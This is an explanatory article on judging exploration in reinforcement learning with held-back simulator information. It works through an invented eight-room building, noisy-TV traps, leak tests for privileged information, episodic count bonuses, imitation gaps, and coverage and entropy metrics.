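# Judging exploration in reinforcement learning with information the agent never sees

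## Why an exploring agent needs an outside judge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting, without being given correct answers. It tries actions in an environment (a maze, a video game, a simulated robot arm), receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. The agent gathers its own data, so what it can learn depends on where it goes. It has to balance exploration, which is acting to gain information about the environment, with exploitation, which is acting to get the most reward from what it already knows. It needs both, but a step used for one usually can't be used for the other.

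Exploitation is fairly easy to measure by adding up the reward. Exploration is harder to measure, because an agent that has missed half of its environment has no record of that half. A common remedy is an evaluator, a program or person that scores the agent's behaviour using facts the agent never sees, such as the true map. An evaluator is needed only if the agent's own signals, its reward and its measure of novelty, can't be used to judge exploration.

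### The learning loop in a building of eight rooms

Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the loop in discrete steps. At step *t* the environment is in some state. The agent selects an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward *r*ₜ. The rule by which the agent selects actions is its policy. An episode is one run from the start to a final state or a step limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode:

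$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t$$

Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected return.

A small invented building makes these terms concrete. It has eight rooms in two rows, and three of them hold prizes.

| Room 1 (start) | Room 2 (prize worth 2) | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 5 (prize worth 6) | Room 6 | Room 7 | Room 8 (prize worth 10) |

Doors connect neighbouring rooms within a row, and connect each room in the upper row to the one below it. Every episode starts in room 1 and lasts at most 12 steps. In each step, the agent goes through one door or picks up one prize. It may take two prizes in an episode, and the prizes are put back before the next episode. The agent has time to collect any two prizes, since no pair takes more than six steps. The best possible return is therefore 10 + 6 = 16.

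The agent does not see this plan. In each room it gets a picture, called an observation, that shows any prize and its value but not the room number. The state is the complete situation as the simulator stores it: the room number, where the prizes are, and which prizes have been taken. Partial observability means that observations leave out part of the state. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) includes it in its formal model through an observation function, which is the probability of each observation given the action and the new state.

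Rooms 3 and 6 have identical furniture, so they give the agent the same picture. *PriPG-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents with help from a better-informed planner, calls it state aliasing when different hidden states produce identical observations. An agent that has seen the picture twice cannot tell from the picture alone whether it has been in two rooms or in one room twice. Its observations therefore don't directly show how many rooms it has visited.

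### What return leaves out

The extrinsic reward is the reward that the task defines, here the value of the prizes. One agent steps into room 2, takes the prize worth 2, goes back and takes the prize worth 6 in room 5. Its return is 8, and it has seen three rooms. Another agent walks through all eight rooms and picks up nothing, for a return of 0. A third goes down to room 5, takes the 6, continues along the lower row to room 8 and takes the 10. It gets the maximum return of 16 without ever seeing rooms 2, 3 and 4. If room 4 had held a prize worth 20, the agent's return would still have been 16.

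The same thing happens with real learning agents. In his master's thesis, *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built a browser demonstration, AIXIjs, to compare several theoretical agents in small grid mazes. The standard maze has 10 × 10 tiles. One of them is a dispenser, which gives the agent 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step the agent is on it. The agent loses 1 point for each step on an ordinary tile. An agent that has found the dispenser can collect about 75 points a step by standing still, and it gives that up with every further step of exploration.

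*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes a reward-seeking agent that explored a good deal in a larger maze but missed the profitable dispenser in the upper centre and settled for a poorer one lower down. In another run, an agent whose only goal was information found a dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of its maze by step 440. Anyone judging by rewards alone would have rated the second agent poorly, even though it did exactly what an explorer should.

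Aslanides tested the reward-seeking agent with two different models of the maze. With the less informed model, the agent sometimes found the dispenser and then left to look for others. The thesis and the 2017 paper both report that the agent explored more with this model, so that finding is firmer than the results on reward, which conflict. The thesis reports a considerably lower average reward with the less informed model, while the 2017 paper reports that the agent performed better with it.

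Return still partly reflects exploration, since an agent that never leaves room 1 will never earn any reward. Amin and colleagues cite maze experiments from 1990 in which Richard Sutton found that taking apparently inferior actions was essential to efficient learning when the maze changed, even though it could reduce reward in the short run. But return is a single total, so it does not separate what the agent found from what it did with that information.

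### Intrinsic reward and the noise trap

In many tasks extrinsic reward is rare, and an agent moving at random may never come across any. Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself. Hou and colleagues write the total as

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}$$

where *r*ᵉ is the extrinsic reward, *r*ⁱ the intrinsic one, and β a weight that sets how much the intrinsic part counts. Some methods make *r*ⁱ the error of the agent's own prediction of what it will observe next. Others pay for states that the agent has not yet met in the current episode.

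An agent's intrinsic reward sometimes tracks its exploration. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues saw their agent's intrinsic reward decay as exploration tapered off, then jump when the agent entered an unseen region after about 20 million steps.

Noise can keep an agent's prediction error high even when the agent is learning nothing. The standard example is a television that shows random static. The agent can never predict the next image, so its error stays high for as long as it watches. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it belongs to the environment and more data can't reduce it. Exploration can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's lack of data. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven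 Learning* (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action to change the channel. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) restates the problem in an argument about agents that run on language models.

According to the 2018 study, partial observability can cause the same failure without any randomness. In the building, the agent sees identical pictures in rooms 3 and 6, but going right from room 3 leads to room 4, while going right from room 6 leads to room 7. An agent that predicts from the current picture alone will keep making errors there, however often it passes through.

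AIXIjs shows the mechanism exactly, because its agents are simple enough to write down. Each holds a set of candidate environments and gives each candidate ν a weight *w*, its current degree of belief. The probability that the agent assigns to a percept *e* (an observation together with a reward) is the weighted average over the candidates:

$$\xi(e) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e)$$

Two of the agents are entropy-seeking, meaning they earn intrinsic reward from improbable percepts. The "Shannon" agent receives −log ξ(*e*), and the "Square" agent receives −ξ(*e*). A third, the "Kullback-Leibler" agent, receives the information gain, which is how much the percept reduces the uncertainty in the agent's weights.

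Suppose a tile next to the starting position emits one of 1,024 equally likely percepts at random (an invented number, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple). Each percept has a probability of 1/1,024, so the Shannon agent earns log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits on every step. Settling a 50/50 question about the maze, such as whether a particular tile is a wall, would earn it 1 bit, once. The Kullback-Leibler agent earns nothing from the noise if all its candidates predict it equally well, because no percept then favours one candidate over another and their weights don't change.

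Aslanides ran this experiment under the name "Hooked on noise". He scored each agent by the percentage of reachable tiles it had visited, a simple form of coverage. None of the agents computes this score, and both numbers in the fraction come from the simulator's hidden state. The Shannon and Square agents got stuck beside the noise source and their scores stayed flat, while the Kullback-Leibler agent explored normally. A plot of intrinsic reward would not have shown that the two agents were stuck, because they kept earning it to the end.

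A second experiment used the standard maze, with no purpose-built trap. The dispenser there gives out reward at random, so it is also a source of noise. The agents knew the floor plan and that there was exactly one dispenser. Once the Shannon and Square agents found it, they stayed, and after 200 steps they had visited about 66% of the reachable tiles on average. They also collected more reward than the agent that was trying to maximise reward. Aslanides could not explain this result and tentatively suspected a bug. Both of their own signals were therefore high even though they had stopped exploring. The 66% is an imperfect measure of what they had left to learn, though, because they already had the map and so knew about the tiles they hadn't visited. When Aslanides made the agents learn the walls as they went, the Kullback-Leibler agent reached 98.8%, the Square agent 86.9% and the Shannon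 agent 72.7%. He attributed part of the Shannon agent's shortfall to weak planning.

### Could a better intrinsic reward replace the judge?

The Kullback-Leibler agent suggests an obvious solution, which is to reward the agent for learning rather than for surprise. Hou and colleagues reward learning progress, the drop in prediction error from one update of the agent's model to the next. They prove, under assumptions that include Gaussian noise, that this reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information.

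One test compares the new learning-progress method with an older curiosity method, which predicts only those features that the agent's actions can affect. The agents control a simulated car, and the experimenters divide its true positions and velocities into 100 bins and count how many each agent visits. The older method reached 90.9% of the bins and the learning-progress method 76.5%. When the experimenters added an action that freezes the true state and returns a random observation, those figures fell to 12.8% and 67.0%. These are averages over five runs, and the new method's results varied widely, but the contrast is large. The experimenters could detect the older method's drop in exploration because they counted bins of the true state. Nobody could have detected it from the agent's intrinsic reward alone.

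Intrinsic rewards are also on different scales. The Square agent's reward always lies between −1 and 0, while the Shannon agent's has no upper limit, so comparing their raw totals does not show which agent explores better.

Even a perfect measure of information gain has a problem, because the agent computes it relative to its own model, which can be wrong. In the maze with one dispenser, the Kullback-Leibler agent that knew the floor plan was right to expect to learn nothing more once it had found the dispenser. If there had been a second dispenser, its expected information gain would still have been zero, because none of its candidate environments allowed for two. In the building, where rooms 3 and 6 have identical pictures, an agent that treats identical pictures as the same room will count seven rooms after visiting all eight. It will also count seven if it visits every room except room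 6, and its own records will not show which happened.

### The agent, the training procedure and the evaluator

An outside judge therefore needs facts that the agent lacks. Robotics researchers call facts about the environment privileged information when some part of the system can read them but the acting agent cannot. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists contact forces, exact velocities and the shape of the terrain, which are available in a simulator but which a physical robot may be unable to sense. The formal definition in *PriPG-RL* adds that the privileged facts must determine the agent's observation. In the building, the full state determines the picture, but the picture of room 3 is not enough to identify the room number.

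Robotics mostly uses this information for training. A critic, which estimates the return that will follow from a situation, may receive the full simulator state during training, while the policy receives only what the robot's sensors will provide. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) describes the general setting in the same way, with the true state available only while the agent learns. This is a legitimate use, but it changes what the information can later prove, because the information has already shaped the policy.

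When judging exploration, it matters which of three parties has access to a fact. The acting agent chooses the actions. The training procedure turns experience into a policy, and includes any critic, any teacher and the code that computes rewards. The evaluator scores the resulting behaviour. Held-back information is privileged information used only to evaluate the agent, never to choose its actions, train it or select it. The bins in the car experiment meet this definition, but the floor plan in the second AIXIjs experiment does not, because Aslanides had given it to the agents. A fact can also lose this status by accident, through leaks that are easy to overlook.

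In the building, the evaluator hides the room numbers, the floor plan and the locations of the three prizes from the agent, and logs the number of each room the agent enters. The log for the agent that took the 6 and then the 10 is 1, 5, 6, 7, 8. That agent has five pictures and a perfect return, neither of which shows that it never entered three rooms and never saw a prize worth 2. The evaluator can find this by comparing the log with the floor plan.

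## Deciding what the agent, the training and the evaluator may each know

Comparing the log with the floor plan is informative only if neither has influenced the agent. An evaluator can check this before the first run by listing every privileged variable and every channel through which one could reach the agent. A channel is anything that the environment or training code passes to the agent, or that shapes what the agent learns.

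### Listing the facts and the channels

In the building, the privileged variables are the room numbers, the floor plan, the place and value of each prize, the number of prizes, and the best possible return of 16. The evaluator's output is also privileged. An agent that could read its coverage score after each step would see the score rise in both room 3 and room 6, and could work out that they are different rooms.

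The evaluator then marks each channel as open or closed to these facts. Some channels must stay partly open, because an agent can't find a prize it can never see.

| Channel | What it could reveal in the building | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Any prize in the current room; the room number | Open for the prize, closed for the number |
| Rewards | The value of a prize the agent takes; whether a room is new | Open for the value, closed for newness |
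| End-of-episode signal | That the agent holds the two best prizes | Closed: every episode runs for 12 steps |
| Resets to chosen states | Where the 10 is, if an episode starts in room 8 | Closed: every episode starts in room 1 |
| Allowed-action list | Which of two identical-looking rooms this is | Closed: the list is the same in every room |
| Feature extractor | Room numbers, if someone trained it to recognise them | Closed: it learns only from the agent's own pictures |
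| Debug fields | The complete state | Closed: only the evaluator's log receives them |

The list of available actions can reveal which room the agent is in, and this is easy to overlook. Room 3 has a door leading down and room 6 has a door leading up, so the agent can tell them apart if the simulator lists only the possible moves. If the list is the same in every room, the agent can still learn that a door is missing by trying to use it, but it then learns this by exploring.

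A feature extractor is a program, usually a neural network, that turns a raw picture into a shorter list of numbers. Training one in advance requires pictures from all over the environment. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* points out that nobody can collect a representative set from a video game without access to the game's internal state, because random play only yields scenes near the start. An extractor trained in advance may therefore contain information about places the agent has never been.

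Many simulators return debug fields, which are diagnostic values meant for the programmer, alongside each observation. One careless line of code can pass these fields to the agent with the observation. If the agent runs on a language model, its instructions and any error messages also count as observations.

An ordinary-looking reward can bring hidden information into training. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, used a grid with an invisible path, where any step off the path resets the agent's position. Agents with a RetNet memory network succeeded in 16% of test episodes when the only reward was for completing the path, and in 75% when they also received 0.1 for each step of progress along it. The simulator has to know where the path is to compute the progress reward, so an evaluator could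 no longer treat the path as information withheld from training.

### A condition that a leak would break

Let *h* be the agent's legitimate history, meaning every observation, reward and action so far that passed through an open channel. Let *z* be a held-back variable, such as the room that contains the prize worth 10. The agent's behaviour is free of *z* if

$$P(a \mid h, z) = P(a \mid h)$$

for every action *a*, every history *h* and every value of *z* that is compatible with that history. Someone who already knows the agent's history can't predict its next action any better by also learning *z*.

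The agent's actions may still depend on *z* through *h*. Once the agent has walked into room 8 and seen the 10, the picture of room 8 is part of its history, and the agent may act on it. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) defines a policy with restricted sight in much the same way. In the paper, a state *s* includes the agent's whole trajectory so far, and *f*(*s*) is the part of *s* that the agent can observe. A policy π meets the definition if *f*(*s*) = *f*(*s*′) implies π(*s*) = π(*s*′).

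The evaluator has to vary *z* to test the condition. In a single fixed building, the 10 is always in room 8, so *z* has only one value and the two sides of the equation are equal even for an agent that reads the floor plan.

This leads to a test. A program draws its random choices from a generator, and the generator's starting number, the seed, determines the whole sequence. With a fixed seed, an agent without a leak chooses its action from its history and its random numbers *u* alone:

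$$a_t = \pi(h_t, u_t)$$

The evaluator runs the agent twice with the same seed, once with *z* and once with a changed value *z*′. The first observation is the same in both runs, and the actions must be the same until an observation differs. "Observation" here includes rewards, end-of-episode signals and everything else that arrives through an open channel. If the actions differ before any observation does, *z* has reached the agent by some other route.

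The agent in the earlier example takes the 6 in room 5 and then the 10 in room 8. Suppose the evaluator swaps the 2 in room 2 with the 10 in room 8. The best possible return is still 16. With the same seed, the agent's first five actions must again be down, take, right, right, right. It first sees a difference when it arrives in room 8 and finds a prize worth 2, so the two runs may diverge from the sixth action on. If the agent's first move in the altered building is right, into room 2, it has headed for the 10 before it legitimately saw anything that could indicate where the 10 was.

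Swapping the prizes in rooms 2 and 5 would be a much weaker test of this agent, because it enters room 5 on its first step and only one action would have to match. The most useful swaps are those the agent discovers late. The evaluator should repeat the test with several swaps and many seeds.

A mismatch is stronger evidence than a match. If a leak raises the agent's probability of going right from 0.5 to 0.6, most random numbers will still produce the same action in both runs, so the leak will usually go unnoticed. An evaluator who can read the action probabilities should compare them directly. One who can't fix the seed, as with many remotely hosted language models, has to compare how often each action occurs over many runs.

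False alarms are also possible. If the agent and the environment share one random generator, moving a prize may use up an extra random number and shift all the later ones. Giving each its own generator prevents this. Some hardware also adds numbers in a varying order, which can change a result slightly. The evaluator should therefore first run the unaltered building twice and confirm that the two runs agree.

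### Extending the test to training

Swapping the prizes tests only how the agent acts after training. Suppose the training code had rewarded the agent for every new room number. The room numbers would then have influenced the agent's weights, the values in its neural network that training adjusts, but the agent would no longer need to read the room numbers. It could pass the test by following the same route in both versions of the building until it saw a different prize.

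A second test covers training. The evaluator shuffles its own labels, such as the room numbers in its log, and leaves the building itself alone. It then repeats the training with the same seeds. If *L* and *L*′ are the original and shuffled labels, the learned weights θ must satisfy

$$\theta(u, L) = \theta(u, L')$$

down to the last digit. Moving the actual prizes would be no use here, because it would change the agent's experience and therefore, quite properly, its weights.

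The shuffle has to disrupt whatever information the training code might be using. If the evaluator only swaps the labels of rooms 3 and 7 throughout, the number of different rooms in each episode stays the same. A hidden bonus for new rooms would then give the same rewards, training would produce the same weights, and the test would miss the leak. Drawing a new random label at every step or giving all rooms the same label avoids this.

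A short training run is usually enough for this test, because a leak in the code changes the weights soon after the code first uses a label. The test does not detect leaks through researchers, who also pass on held-back information if they read the scores and then adjust the agent's settings.

### A signal that ends the game

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, by Yuri Burda and colleagues, shows how information can still get through after an experimenter has deliberately blocked the obvious route. They trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and rewarded each agent only for the error in its own predictions. They used the game score only to evaluate the trained agents.

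Withholding the score is not enough to test curiosity alone. When a game ends, the simulator sends a "done" signal, and standard learning code then counts all later reward as zero. An agent that receives +1 for every step it is alive will therefore learn to stay alive. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and loses a life by missing it. Staying alive means hitting bricks, so this constant reward is enough for a high score without any curiosity. If the rewards are negative, the agent will try to end the game as quickly as possible.

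Two agents can appear to explore differently because their intrinsic rewards have different signs. Squared prediction error is never negative, so it gives an agent a reason to survive. The Square agent in AIXIjs has a reward that is never positive, so it would have a reason to end any game that could end early.

Burda and colleagues removed the "done" signal from training, so the agent's estimate of future reward included rewards after death. The agents still tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. This effect is legitimate because the agents observed the restart themselves.

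When agents received neither the score nor the end signal, those that predicted features related to their own actions still scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Agents that predicted random features did so in 70%. Neither signal can explain these results. Some curious agents did worse than random play, for example in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. The study cautions that the score is only a proxy for exploration, and suggests that it often rises with curiosity because game designers lay out their games to lead players towards new things.

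Later work shows that removing the end signal can also severely impair learning. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) trained A2C, a standard algorithm, on Catch, a small game about catching a falling ball. On a scale where random play scores 0 and ideal play scores 1, it reached 0.996. When Luo hid the end signal, the score dropped to 0.0007, although the game still restarted as before. An artificial signal every 29 steps brought the score back to 0.992. In a simplified Breakout, hiding the signal barely changed the reward rate, but that test used a different learning algorithm, so the difference can't be attributed to the game alone.

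An agent whose performance collapses without the signal may therefore still explore well, but have a learning algorithm that needs its experience divided into separate episodes. Ending every episode after a fixed number of steps divides the experience without revealing whether the agent succeeded, so every episode in the building runs for 12 steps.

An evaluator can also test for dependence on the signal. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from demonstrations or learn a reward function, includes two tasks with three states each. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in preference for ending early will do badly on the +1 task and well on the −1 task, so testing it only on the −1 task could make it look competent.

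### Counting states that the agent can't distinguish

Exploration bonuses can bring hidden state into training in a similar way. Much of the evidence comes from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent typically sees a patch of 7 × 7 squares and the map changes from one episode to the next. Several successful methods there pay an episodic bonus, which rewards states that are new within the current episode. One of them, NovelD, computes

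$$b = \max\big(w(s') - \alpha\, w(s),\ 0\big)\cdot \mathbb{1}[N_e(s') = 1]$$

when the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′. Here *w* measures how novel a state is compared with everything met in training, α is a weight, and *N*ₑ(*s*′) counts the visits to *s*′ in this episode. The last factor is 1 on the first visit and 0 afterwards.

The success of NovelD, RIDE and AGAC depended on the count, though their inventors had presented it as a minor addition. When Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) removed it in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, all three methods failed to learn.

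Whether the counter leaks information depends on what it counts, and published descriptions differ. Henaff and colleagues say it counts the full observations the agent encounters. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023), which includes new runs of NovelD's official code, reports that NovelD and RIDE count the state of the entire grid, including what lies outside the 7 × 7 view. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) says NovelD's counter uses exact (*x*, *y*) coordinates. In *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022), Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues call the MiniGrid counts privileged information from the simulator. An evaluator should settle the question by reading the code that was run.

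In the building, a counter that uses room numbers rewards one more room than a counter that uses pictures. The extra reward gives the training procedure information that the agent's pictures don't contain. The trained policy never receives a room number, so it would still pass the prize-swapping test.

Counting has a different problem in richer environments. MiniHack is a set of tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack, and its observations include a clock, so no two observations in an episode are the same. Every state therefore counts as new, and the bonus can't distinguish new states from familiar ones. Standard NovelD failed there. Henaff and colleagues tried counting only the agent's (*x*, *y*) position, which solved a task about crossing several rooms but failed on one that required using an object. Counting the game's text messages had the opposite result. Across 16 tasks, counting positions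 again worked well for navigation, while counting messages worked well for tasks based on skills.

The position is not a secret in MiniHack, because the agent's observation already includes it. The privileged information is the designer's knowledge that position matters for this task. A follow-up by Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, shows how much depends on that choice. They compared an episodic bonus with a global one, which counts visits over all of training, on the task with several rooms and a new map in every episode. These are average rewards over five runs:

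| What the bonus counts | Global bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Message | 0.99 | 0.59 |

The episodic bonus looks far better when both bonuses use positions, but the global bonus looks far better when they use messages. The 0.59 varied widely between runs, but the reversal is clear. Henaff and colleagues attribute it to what stays constant between maps. The goal moves, so a global bonus may already have run out at the goal's new position, whereas a message that a door has opened means progress on every map. An evaluator who tested only one of these features would have wrongly concluded that one bonus is better in general.

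The 2022 study proposed replacing the hand-picked feature with a learned one. Its method, E3B, turns each state into a list of numbers φ and pays

$$b_t = \phi_t^{\top} C_{t-1}^{-1} \phi_t, \qquad C_{t-1} = \sum_{i<t} \phi_i \phi_i^{\top} + \lambda I$$

where the matrix *C* summarises the states met so far in the episode, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps *C* invertible. If φ simply gives each state its own separate entry, the bonus after *n* earlier visits is 1/(*n* + λ). With λ = 0.1, a first visit earns 10 and a second about 0.9. With a learned φ, a state that merely resembles earlier ones also earns less. The network learns φ by predicting which action the agent took between two consecutive states, so it tends to ignore things that the agent can't affect, such as the clock.

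E3B used no hand-picked feature and did better than the other methods over the 16 MiniHack tasks. But on some skill tasks, the experimenters limited the action list to the actions needed for the solution, because no method made progress with the full list. Every method had this advantage, so the comparison is still fair, but the results don't show that E3B could have found the useful actions by itself.

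Ramesh and colleagues tried to do without the simulator's counts by rewarding an agent for experiences that lead to surprising long-term consequences, using predictions based on its whole history. On MiniGrid, their method clearly beat earlier ones when none had access to the counts. It was competitive with methods that used the counts only when the agent also had a panoramic view. Because that view lets the agent observe more, the second result shows only that one source of information can make up for another.

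Hou and colleagues divide episodic bonuses into those that count states and those that measure similarity to states already visited. The method in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) belongs to the second group. NovelD did well in the paper's test environment at first. When the experimenters added a little random noise to the state, NovelD failed completely, but the new method still worked.

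A bonus computed only from observations may still do little for an agent that forgets them. In the hidden-path task, Malegaonkar and colleagues added E3B's bonus to agents with different memory networks. The success rate rose from 16% to 56% with RetNet, but only from 14% to 18% with GRU, an older type. For agents without memory, it fell from 6% to almost nothing. If performance drops after an evaluator closes the counter channel, weak memory may be part of the reason.

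### Teachers, critics and sidekicks

Training may use privileged information, which the agent won't have at test time, as long as the experimenter declares it. The information can go to a critic, as in robotics, or to a teacher that demonstrates good actions. *Learning to Explore in POMDPs with Informational Rewards* (Xie, Bhamidipaty et al., 2024) uses *i* for information about the true state that the simulator provides at each training step but not at test time.

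In *Sidekick Policy Learning for Active Visual Exploration*, Ramakrishnan and Grauman train an agent to control a camera and reconstruct a full 360-degree scene from a few narrow glimpses. A helper, which they call a sidekick, can see the whole scene but is present only during training. One version of the sidekick finds the individual views that reveal most about the rest of the scene and gives the agent an additional reward for visiting them. Another demonstrates a sequence of informative views, using only camera movements that the agent could make itself.

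Teachers have a particular weakness when the student must learn to explore. Xie and colleagues give the example of driving to work. Someone who knows all the traffic conditions takes the best route immediately and never checks a traffic report, so a student who copies that driver never learns to check one either. The resulting difference between teacher and student is called the imitation gap.

Weihs and colleagues prove what the student learns instead. If it imitates the teacher as closely as its own observations allow, then for each observation *o* its policy is the average of the teacher's actions over all the states that look like *o*:

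$$\pi^{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^{\text{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\big]$$

Suppose the building had a single prize, in room 2 or room 5 with equal probability. A teacher who knows where it is goes right from room 1 in half the episodes and down in the other half. Room 1 looks the same each time, so the student learns to choose at random and ends up in an empty room half the time. It should then go back and try the other room, but the teacher has never demonstrated this because it has never been in an empty room.

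The consequences can be worse than wasted steps. In an example by Weihs and colleagues, one door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with an unknown code. Of the other doors, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and their positions change in every episode. With four doors, a teacher that knows the positions always gets 2. A student that imitates it picks at random among the three doors without a code and gets −2/3 on average. An agent that doesn't know the positions would do best to work out the code by trial and error and get 1 each time. The student has learned to avoid the door with the code, so later training by reward has to undo the imitation first.

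*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) and *IGDrivSim* (2024), a benchmark for autonomous driving, describe the same failure. One remedy is to imitate selectively. Weihs and colleagues train a second network to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. The student imitates the teacher where the second network succeeds and learns from reward elsewhere. In a grid task, they also found that students learned better from teachers whose field of view was closer to their own. The demonstrating sidekick avoids part of the problem because it demonstrates how to look around, and its guidance fades as training proceeds.

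Xie and colleagues object that reward alone may be too weak a signal for learning a complicated search. They use the privileged information to pay for finding things out:

$$r_t = \lVert F(i_{t+1}) - g(h_t) \rVert^2 - \lVert F(i_{t+1}) - g(h_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

*F*(*i*) is a compressed version of the privileged information, trained to keep only what helps with the task, and *g*(*h*) is a guess at it from the agent's history. The agent receives a bonus equal to the amount by which each new observation reduces the error of this guess. In the building with one prize, let *F* be 1 if the prize is in room 2 and 0 if it is in room 5. Before the agent looks, the best guess is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. Looking into either room reveals where the prize is, so an agent with a well-trained *g* receives 0.25 even if the room is empty, whereas a teacher who already knew where the prize was would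 not have demonstrated looking there.

### Claims that survive shared information

An evaluation supports weaker claims if training used the same facts as the evaluator. How much weaker depends mainly on whether the agent is tested in an environment it did not train in.

If the agent is trained and tested in the same building, and its training reward used the room numbers, a log showing that it visited all eight rooms is poor evidence of discovery. The agent may be repeating a route it learned in training with the help of the room numbers. If the finished policy passes the prize-swapping test, the evaluator can still claim that it follows this route without reading any room numbers.

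A test in new buildings supports a stronger claim. Even if training used the plans of some buildings, the plan of a new one can still be withheld from the agent. If the agent then covers the new building well, it has learned a way of exploring that works without privileged information, even though it needed such information to learn it. Henaff and colleagues trained agents on houses in Habitat, a photorealistic simulator, and then measured how much of the map each agent revealed in houses it had never entered. Their agents trained on intrinsic reward alone, so the result is also evidence about learning to explore without the map.

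If one method counted true room numbers in training and another counted pictures, a difference in their coverage may come from the information rather than the method. The evaluator can give the room counter to both methods or to neither. Ramesh and colleagues chose the second option and compared methods without the simulator's counts. If only one method can use the room numbers, the evaluator should report its result as that of a method with access to the true state. Training the agent on the evaluator's own score further weakens the claim that it explores well, even if it is tested in a new building, because it may have learned to raise the score in ways that have little to do with exploring.

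## Measuring how much of the environment was covered

With the channels settled, the evaluator has a log of where the agent went and needs a formula that turns the log into a score. The simplest is coverage, the share of a defined set of places that the agent reached:

$$C = \frac{N_{\text{visited}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) uses this formula to compare expert demonstrators who have full information about a task with experts who have some of that information hidden from them, and reports that the experts with less information explored more. The denominator counts only accessible states. If the building had a ninth room with no door and the evaluator counted it too, no agent could score above 89%.

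### Two explorers and two rankings

Suppose the evaluator lifts the 12-step limit, runs two agents for 80 steps each, and logs the agent's room number at each step. Explorer A walks through all eight rooms twice, then spends the remaining 64 steps in room 1 trying to use a door that doesn't exist. Its log has 66 entries for room 1 and two entries for each of the other seven rooms. Explorer B circles through rooms 1, 2, 6 and 5 for the whole run, spending 20 steps in each. A's coverage is 100% and B's is 50%.

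The other common score is the entropy of visits. If *N*(*s*) is the number of steps the agent spent in place *s*, then

$$p(s) = \frac{N(s)}{\sum_{s'} N(s')}, \qquad H = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

where places with no visits add nothing to the sum. Entropy is 0 if the agent stays in one place and reaches its maximum if the agent divides its time equally among all of them. For eight rooms, the maximum is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The two explorers score

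$$H_A = -0.825\log_2 0.825 - 7\,(0.025\log_2 0.025) \approx 1.16, \qquad H_B = -4\,(0.25\log_2 0.25) = 2$$

B therefore has the higher entropy. Raising 2 to the power *H* makes the entropies easier to interpret, because it gives the number of equally visited rooms that would produce the same entropy. That number is 4 for B but about 2.2 for A, which spent most of its time in one room.

Coverage shows whether the agent missed anything, while entropy measures how evenly it spread its time. In the building, one look at a room reveals any prize and its value, so A has seen all three prizes, while B has never seen the prize worth 10 in room 8. Coverage is the better measure here of what the agent could have discovered, because B's higher entropy comes from looking at the same four rooms repeatedly.

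Repeat visits are more useful if the rooms change. Suppose each prize is in its place only half of the time, at random. An agent that visits a prize room twice then misses the prize with probability 1/4, while one that visits 20 times almost never misses it. A's coverage of 100% would overstate what it has learned, although B would still have no information about half of the building.

Some formulas take both concerns into account by giving each further visit to a place less weight than the one before. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) describes a whole family of them, running from measures related to entropy to a minimax criterion, under which the worst-covered place decides the score. *Behavioral Exploration* (2025), a paper on agents that learn to explore from demonstrations, gives a simple formula with the same property:

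$$\text{cov} = \left(\sum_s \frac{1}{N(s)+\lambda}\right)^{-1}$$

The constant λ prevents division by zero. With λ = 1, an unvisited room adds 1 to the sum, a room with 2 visits adds 1/3, and a room with 20 visits adds about 0.05. Unvisited rooms therefore contribute the most to the sum and lower the score.

| Measure | Explorer A | Explorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Entropy of visits | 1.16 bits | 2.00 bits |
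| Entropy divided by its maximum | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Score from *Behavioral Exploration*, λ = 1 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Fewest visits to any room | 2 | 0 |
| Revisits per visited room | 9 | 19 |

Dividing entropy by its maximum makes environments of different sizes easier to compare. *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare* (2026) does this and reports the range of visited states separately, so readers can tell whether a route covered much of the environment or only spread its visits evenly.

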